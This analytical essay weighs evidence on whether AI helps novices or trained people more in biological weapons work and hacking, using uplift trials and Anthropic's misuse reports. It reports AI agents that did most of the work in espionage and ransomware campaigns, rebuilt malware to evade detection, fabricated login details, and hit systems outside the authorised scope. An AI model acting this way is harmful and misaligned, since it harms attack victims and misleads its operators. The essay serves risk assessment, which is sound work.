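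Some lone attackers have used drones to scout their targets and guns to carry out the attack. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had flown a drone over them beforehand, and a drone was also used for reconnaissance in one of the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. Where guns are easy to get, an armed drone gives a lone attacker little advantage, because it takes more work, creates more chances of arrest, and is less reliable than a gun.

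## Does AI help novices or trained biologists more?

Unlike the record of drone use, uplift trials in biology have control groups, so they can show more directly what a tool adds.

The need for such trials became clearer in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that this result did not show whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they could not do otherwise.

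### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices a lot on written and coding tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial with 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science, and answered questions over two months, using AI on some tasks but not others. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and they did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, each with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

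Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means 5 successes for every 95 failures, or odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. The same odds ratio would raise an accuracy of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

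The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. But the benefit varied between tasks. On one coding task, AI raised the average score from 17% to 78%. On a long virology task, people with AI scored 53%, slightly lower than the 58% scored by people without it. The researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this left less for AI to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

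Zhang, Knight and colleagues also had expert scores on four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the troubleshooting questions that o3 had done well on, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

The trial shows that AI can help novices outscore unaided experts on some written tests, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. Because no experts used AI, the trial does not show that AI helps novices more than experts.

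The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model alone scored 61% and the novices with AI scored 42%. Many novices could presumably have improved their scores by copying a good model's answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But when two models disagree, a novice may have no way to tell which is right. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

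On one test, the novices with AI clearly did better than the best model alone. They scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, while the model scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Those finds may partly explain the novices' higher score.

Novices were also far too confident. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than in a written test, because one mistake can waste weeks.

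Anthropic has also tested how much AI helps people with planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it was one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In July 2025 the institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed no comparable trial for six other AI companies.

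### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest wet-lab trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the average member of the public. Righetti, one of the senior authors, had earlier published assumed success rates for people coached by AI.

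The participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Three core tasks together modelled the work of making a virus.

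Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative gain is therefore 0.79, which would mean that AI made success slightly less likely. But with only nine successes, one more or one fewer changes the ratio a lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

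Amodei claimed that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. For these novices and these tasks, this interval includes a doubling but narrowly excludes a tripling. Success would be unlikely even with a tripling, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 20%.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but both groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey of forecasters, which covered 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

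Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter for security. Its result is much better evidence against a very large improvement in novices' performance than against a modest one.

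Some results suggest a modest improvement. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. This result is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

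People with AI also got further in the other tasks, even when they did not finish. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

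AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on manual technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It seemed to help less with another core task, analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, even though that sounds better suited to a computer. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the correct ones. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools for biology make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so this obstacle may not last.

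The cell-culture result also weakens the common assumption that tacit knowledge has to come from a mentor. Experts had expected the task to be hard without one, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so watching somebody do the work may teach much of what is hard to write down.

Novices also seem to have struggled to use the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph of their work might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

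The trial's completion rates are a poor guide to what a determined person would achieve outside it. Participants had some advantages over a lone attacker, since they received a laboratory, equipment, materials and hourly pay, and could practise each task separately without joining the results into one project. But their work was also harder in some ways, because they could not study the subject at home or ask anybody for advice.

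A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points in a similar direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

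According to the published totals, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had succeeded after a second attempt. But the text mentions only one additional success in the internet group, which would make two. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial cannot show how many would have succeeded unaided. Its observations of how people used AI are more informative than its totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided this problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

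### Biologists with doctorates

Most recent trials of trained people come from Anthropic, which has repeatedly asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. The task tests specialised knowledge and planning but involves no laboratory work. The marking scheme includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that biologists who used the model scored an average of 0.67 out of 1. This was 1.97 times the score of biologists with only the internet, who therefore averaged about 0.34. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The trend suggests that trained people were gaining more from each new model, but later results fit this pattern less clearly.

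| Model the biologists used | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 days |

Claude Opus 4.6 was a stronger biology model than Opus 4.5 overall, but the people using it wrote worse protocols. They had one less day for the task, and the groups were so small that a few weak participants could affect the average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card also gives slightly different figures for Opus 4.5, including a lower score of 0.61 and 5.6 failures. Differences of this size between successive models are hard to interpret.

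The 2026 trial for Mythos Preview compared 12 biologists using that model with 6 who had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the people with the model wrote significantly better protocols, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four.

Like the novices, these biologists did not clearly improve on the model. In five further runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol alone, with extra software tools, and averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. But each of those runs had three to five failures, more than the best biologist with the model had. So some trained people may add a lot to a model, even if the average one adds little.

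Anthropic also changed its threshold for judging these results. It had originally treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of growing capability, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 before the Mythos Preview trial. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the original threshold but not the new one. The change is defensible because a protocol with four critical failures does not work, but readers who see only that the model missed the threshold would not know how much Anthropic had lowered it.

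Anthropic found similarly mixed results in more open-ended work. For the Opus 4.6 system card, it asked 20 molecular biologists with doctorates to design new biological workflows. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but the expert graders did not generally agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and graders found technical gaps in even the best scenarios.

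### Does AI make up for missing expertise?

Anthropic's more recent exercises compare biologists who all have doctorates but differ in how specialised they are. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes six two-person teams that planned how to protect a crop from a disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

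Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", but six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The exercise also had no teams without AI, so it could not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that similar plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the teams had 16 hours.

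When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three generalist teams. But Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and that the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two exercises make it plausible that a current model can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist in written plans, but they don't show that it can do the same for somebody who has never studied biology. Having a partner who knew how to use the model may also have helped, whereas the novices in Hong's laboratory had only four hours of training with AI.

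Specialists still seem to be better at catching mistakes. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, they noticed that two parts of a design conflicted, which the model had not flagged. Anthropic found more generally that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans. The errors included figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or turned out to be guesses.

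By contrast, several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One of them suggested that this may be because people find it harder to recognise a model's errors outside their own field. A beginner can overrate an answer because they don't see what is wrong with it.

A small chemistry trial for the Mythos 5 card produced evidence on both sides. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model, and three had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that people with more expertise, and more skill at questioning the model, got more capability from it. But chemists who were not weapons experts also did significantly better with the model than without it.

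These observations are consistent if an expert with AI produces the best work while a less expert person improves the most. But the expert might have done nearly as well without AI, and Anthropic notes that experts can already make credible plans for catastrophic harm without a model. A trial would need a comparison group of similar experts without AI to measure how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's overall judgements also leave the question open. It thinks Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5, gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but it is less certain how much the model could help people who already have expertise. It thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It is not sure whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with only basic technical training, but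 it applies safeguards on the assumption that it could. These judgements are based on small exercises, and MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, has urged Anthropic to scale up its tests with people.

### Comparing people across skill levels

A trial OpenAI published in January 2024 came closest to directly comparing how much AI helps novices and trained biologists. It gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared results with and without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised the completeness of the experts' answers by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.41. The experts gained more on both measures, but neither group's gains were statistically significant.

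RAND, an American think tank, also found no significant effect in a 2024 trial with experts, students and novices. One model slightly lowered participants' scores and another slightly raised them. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. OpenAI's students also had some relevant education, so its comparison provides little evidence about complete beginners.

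The newer trials cannot fill this gap, because they differ in the participants' skill and in almost everything else. Zhang, Knight and colleagues counted correct answers, Hong and colleagues counted people who finished laboratory tasks, and Anthropic awarded points for written protocols. A protocol that scores 1.97 times as high is not necessarily 1.97 times as likely to work. If every protocol still contains a fatal mistake, none will work as written, with or without AI.

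Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials comes from how they measure success. Both novices and trained people usually do better with AI when researchers give credit for partial progress, but neither group has shown a clear gain when researchers count only complete success on the hardest tasks. Comparing the novices' completion rate in the laboratory with the biologists' scores for a written plan makes AI look more useful to biologists than it might if both groups were measured the same way.

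The comparison also depends on each group's starting score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 5.4 times as high as novices without it. Experts started at 22%, so the same relative gain would take them to about 120%, which is impossible. A relative measure is therefore biased towards novices on that test.

Absolute gain avoids this problem, but novices could still gain more than experts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% on the same test by itself, so a novice who copied its answers would gain about 43 points and an expert about 26. When a model can do the whole task, the user's skill no longer affects the score, and whoever started lowest gains most. Experts could gain more only by improving on the model's answers, for example by correcting its mistakes.

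Laboratory work is different because the user still has to carry it out. A novice may know what to do but lack the technique, or may follow a wrong instruction without noticing. A trained biologist has the technique and may notice the mistake, but may also need less help. Either could gain more on Wiblin's S-shaped curve. The trials so far support only half of what the capable-group view predicts. Novices improved a lot at written tasks and then mostly failed to complete the hardest laboratory work, but nobody has shown that AI helps trained people do better at that work.

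No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists' wet-lab work with and without AI, which is the largest gap in the evidence about who gains most. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that AI could speed up laboratory research by improving existing methods, but it tested the model's ideas and did not compare groups of people.

These trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, while AI companies were releasing new models every few months. METR warns that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. A trial with trained biologists would face the same delay and would probably cost more, because their time is expensive and they are harder to recruit than students.

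## Does AI help unskilled or skilled hackers more?

Criminals and spies have already used AI in real attacks on computer systems, so the evidence on hacking includes incidents as well as trials. Before most of these incidents happened, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tried to predict who would benefit. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rated the uplift expected over two years for three classes of attacker, on a scale that rises from "minimal" through "moderate" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

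| Part of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | moderate | moderate | uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | uplift | uplift | significant, from a low base |
| Making tools | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal | moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | minimal | minimal | none |
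| Taking data out | uplift | uplift | uplift |

In the NCSC's table, less-skilled hackers have the highest rating for how much AI would help them study and deceive their targets. But the NCSC considered highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Both judgements can be right if novices improve more relative to where they started, while states can attempt things that novices cannot. The table also implies that novices would break into more accounts and devices but then get stuck, because AI would not help them move through a network.

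The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, largely repeated the agency's earlier view. The agency expected that only highly capable states would exploit AI's full potential in the near term, and that novices would gain partly through tools sold by skilled criminals. It also said fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

### Attackers with little skill

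The clearest example of AI helping an unskilled hacker is a criminal who sold ransomware rather than using it. Anthropic (2025) reported that this person, who had only basic coding skills, used its Claude model to make several versions and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. The seller apparently could not have written or repaired the core parts without Claude.

The buyers probably gained less. The NCSC had noted in 2024 that criminals were already selling hacking capability as a service, so buyers could have bought ransomware from another seller. They also still had to get into a victim's network.

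North Korea's remote-work fraud can count as a gain for the unskilled or the skilled, depending on whether we consider the individual workers or the organisation behind them. To earn money despite sanctions, the regime places workers with false identities in foreign technology companies, and it used to train them for years beforehand. Anthropic found that people who could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing interviews and keeping jobs at large American companies. But they worked for a capable organisation that had run this scheme since before language models existed. It was short of trained people, and AI removed the shortage.

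Amazon's security researchers found an attacker who seems to have had no such organisation. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network, in about 55 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that Amazon judged the attacker to have limited technical skill and to have used several commercial AI services in every phase of the operation.

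The attacker's skill remained limited even with AI. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026), the attacker used no newly discovered flaws, breached poorly protected devices, and struggled against well-defended systems. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls*, Amazon's security chief says that AI lets less sophisticated attackers "operate at greater scale". Opportunistic hackers were searching the internet for weakly protected devices long before AI, so this attacker might have breached some of the 600 without it, and the figure doesn't measure how much AI helped.

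### Spies, criminals and students

Experienced attackers have used AI for more ambitious work. In one of Anthropic's August 2025 cases, a criminal the company calls sophisticated targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole personal data and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thinks the operation would have needed a team without AI.

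Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation that the company detected a month later. A Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

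This group probably gained labour more than knowledge. It was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it relied mostly on existing open-source tools, which its engineers connected to Claude. It might have attacked the same organisations without AI, but would have needed more people or more time. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting login details that did not work, so operators had to check its results. Checking is presumably easier for professional hackers than for beginners.

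Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic links to the well-known group Midnight Blizzard. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and stole a drone's vision software, which they spent several days analysing. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Defenders can normally slow an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, so automating this rebuilding could matter more to a professional group than any single new tool.

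Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, made similar gains in speed. In one attack, they took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they breached a software company and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A Chinese-speaking group in the same report is harder to classify. Two members were undergraduates in computing and communications, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations and ran AI around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Although these two were still students, they had relevant training and worked as part of a team, so they were closer to capable hackers than to novices.

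A French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, is the best candidate for a lone person who gained a great deal from AI. In spring 2026 the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. They stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a service for looking up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats. But the hacktivist also built several custom tools, and it is hard to tell how much of that work came from their own skill and how much from Claude's.

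Anthropic concludes from these cases that the main difference between state hackers and smaller criminal groups is now intent, not sophistication. CyberScoop reported this as AI removing state hackers' former skill advantage. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that several kinds of attacker now use AI in similar ways against familiar weaknesses. The hacktivist breached a third of the chosen targets, probably a larger share than the Chinese state group did, but a political party's website is likely to be easier to breach than a government agency. Anthropic also found no hacking with its most capable models, so its cases reveal little about what the best hackers could do with the best AI.

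### Forty testers with and without AI

A controlled trial gives a better measure of how much AI helps. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises somebody to attack its network and report the weaknesses. The study paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everybody had eight hours to attack an identical test network, and earned one to eight points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity. The study also ran the AI once without a person.

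| Result | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | no |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. All 40 people got into the outer part of the network, but AI raised the share who reached the internal part from 15% to 65%, an increase of 50 percentage points, or 4.3 times the share without AI. No such result exists yet for trained people in biology.

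Weaker testers may have gained more from AI than stronger ones. AI more than quadrupled the median score, but the highest scorer worked without it. That person earned 30% of the no-AI group's points, while the other 19 averaged about 20 points each. This is consistent with AI bringing ordinary testers closer to the best ones without improving the best. It could also be due to chance in which group the strongest tester joined, because the trial compared people of similar experience, not beginners with experts.

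AI seems to have helped people get into the internal network more than it helped them once they were there. Those who got in without AI demonstrated weaknesses on an average of 8 machines or other assets across the whole network, compared with 7.8 for those who got in with AI. But the three who got in without AI were probably unusually good, so this comparison may understate how much AI helped people once they were inside.

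Scores can mislead. On its own, the AI outscored the average person with AI but never reached the internal network. People working with the AI intervened 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next. The largest share of interventions, 31%, came while they were trying to extend an attack that had already gained some access. In this trial at least, human judgement mattered most at this stage, where the NCSC had expected AI to be little help to anyone.

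Fifteen of the people with AI also attacked systems they had no permission to touch, compared with two people in the other group. The AI group made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, while the other group made 8. Criminals have no authorised limits to break, but the result suggests that attackers who delegate to AI may also hit systems they never meant to attack.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, half of whom had at least three years of it. About 95% had used language models for this work in the previous year, so skilled people are using the technology too. Most of those who had used the models said they still had to intervene.

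### Models working alone

The researchers used a fast model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, partly because it rarely refused authorised testing work. Stronger models need less help. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, and by 2025 they were completing some tasks that typically require at least ten years of experience.

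In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, AISI had tested a newer version that completed this simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

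AISI also measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that newer models had already exceeded that trend.

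The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 now looks doubtful. Anthropic's 2026 cases include operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision, although people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. The NCSC's language has also become more urgent. In its December 2026 publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

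As with written biology tests, models that can do the whole task may help unskilled people most, if they can get access. Anthropic did not immediately release Mythos Preview to the public, and its newest models have safeguards against hacking. But AISI cites estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them, trail the leading models by only four to eight months. It says the gap has narrowed over two years.

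A rough calculation shows that such a gap gives little protection. If hacking ability lags by the same four to eight months, and the length of tasks the leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models can handle tasks about 30% to 55% as long. They would reach the leaders' current level within a few months. The calculation assumes that the general gap applies to hacking, where the true gap could be larger or smaller.

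Attackers have other ways around a company's controls. The French hacktivist worked for a month entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers. Several groups in the 2026 report used free software that connects a model to hacking tools and organises its work, so they could skip some of the engineering that the Chinese state group did itself in 2025.

Skill can still matter when more people have access to AI. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. A state or an organised group is likely to have more resources than a beginner in all of these areas.

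### More attacks, harder attacks or more damage

Which hackers AI helps more can depend on whether we measure the number of attacks, their difficulty or the harm they do. The unskilled attacker described by Amazon breached far more systems than the Chinese state group. But the state group carried out harder attacks, getting into some major organisations, while the unskilled attacker avoided well-defended systems.

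Damage depends on what happens after a break-in. A compromised firewall gives an attacker a way into a network, but the harm to its owner may range from having to replace the device to a ransomware attack. A stolen list of people's political opinions may be worth little money and still put them in danger. The most automated attacks are also not necessarily the most harmful. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious breaches in its 2026 report, a person directed every step.

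States appear to be responsible for most attacks on Britain's essential services. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. With 200 incidents, a 10% increase in state attacks would add 15, while attacks by everyone else would have to increase by 30% to add as many. The figures include attacks that didn't use AI, and may leave out criminal attacks that never reached the agency.

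The NCSC's newest forecasts emphasise volume. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, looks ahead to 2028. The agency's annual review from the same month, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency expects AI-powered ransomware to hit British infrastructure by 2028.

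The incidents so far fit this emphasis. AI has let people with little skill attack many weakly protected targets, and it has let trained people do the work of larger teams. Unskilled attackers may well have gained more in relative terms, because some of them could do very little before. But the best measurement of an absolute gain is the 50-point increase in the penetration-testing trial, which recruited and matched people for their testing experience, and no comparable trial has measured beginners.

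### The misuse that companies catch

AI companies reported most of the known incidents, and they can see only the misuse they detect on their own models. *Anthropic*, an Expert Insights article about the August 2025 cases, warns that more sophisticated gangs probably either hide better or use models with weaker safeguards.

Suppose a company has 100 skilled attackers and 900 unskilled ones among its users, and catches 20% of the skilled and 80% of the unskilled. It will ban 20 skilled attackers and 720 unskilled ones. Skilled attackers are 10% of the attackers but less than 3% of those banned, so a count of banned accounts would greatly understate their share of the attackers using AI.

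The choice of which cases to publish can create the opposite bias. Anthropic says its 2026 case studies are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. A state spying campaign is more likely to meet that standard than a beginner's failed break-in. The case studies may therefore overrepresent capable attackers, even if the accounts they were drawn from underrepresent them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reduced the second problem by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8% of the variation. They infer that the attackers who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

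The data don't fully support that inference. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not how much AI helped the person using it. The data also cover only accounts that Anthropic detected, banned and knew enough about to include. Beginners who achieved nothing worth noticing and experts who hid their work would both tend to be missing, which could make skill look less important than it is.

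The same data suggest that attackers' use of AI changed during the year. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most attackers used Claude for preparation, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered. But the researchers saw more people with low or moderate skill using it during live attacks, which nobody would have expected from the NCSC's 2024 table.

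In July 2026, Microsoft published its own description of a method that the Russian spies used, which supports that part of Anthropic's account. But outside confirmation of an attack does not show how much AI contributed to it, because the company whose model the attacker used usually holds that record.

AI companies may have no record of attacks that use open-weight models. A state that runs a model on its own computers has no account for a company to ban, and the NCSC suggested in 2024 that highly capable states might have enough malware to train their own model. The shortage of very advanced AI-driven attacks in company reports is therefore weak evidence that states are not carrying them out.

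## Can AI supply the skill and organisation that drones could not?

A drone can replace an aircraft, but Islamic State and both armies in Ukraine still had to find engineers, buyers and trainers. AI models can do some of the work of an engineer or a trainer, so organisation may matter less for AI than it did for drones.

Islamic State had already tried to replace an organisation on the ground with advice from a distance. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe its "virtual plotters", who used encrypted messages to recruit sympathisers abroad, help them choose targets and dates, and give them technical, financial and sometimes emotional support. These plotters did most of what a physical network used to do. A language model could take over the technical part and advise far more people at once, but it could not ship explosives to anyone. Islamic State did ship them to the two brothers in Australia,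 who still failed to finish their poison-gas device with remote advice.

### What a model can replace

Islamic State sent trainers to ISWAP rather than relying on manuals, presumably because a manual cannot answer questions or examine a broken drone. An AI model can do both to some extent, and the argument that AI can replace staff starts there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, AI systems can help users solve problems in real time by video and audio, and can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

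OpenAI tested its models' tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. These results date from August 2025, and later models are much stronger. But multiple-choice questions can test only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words.

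Models also need less supervision than they once did, as the Chinese state group's spying campaign showed. When a model can finish a task alone, the user's skill matters less, and one person may be able to do what used to take a team.

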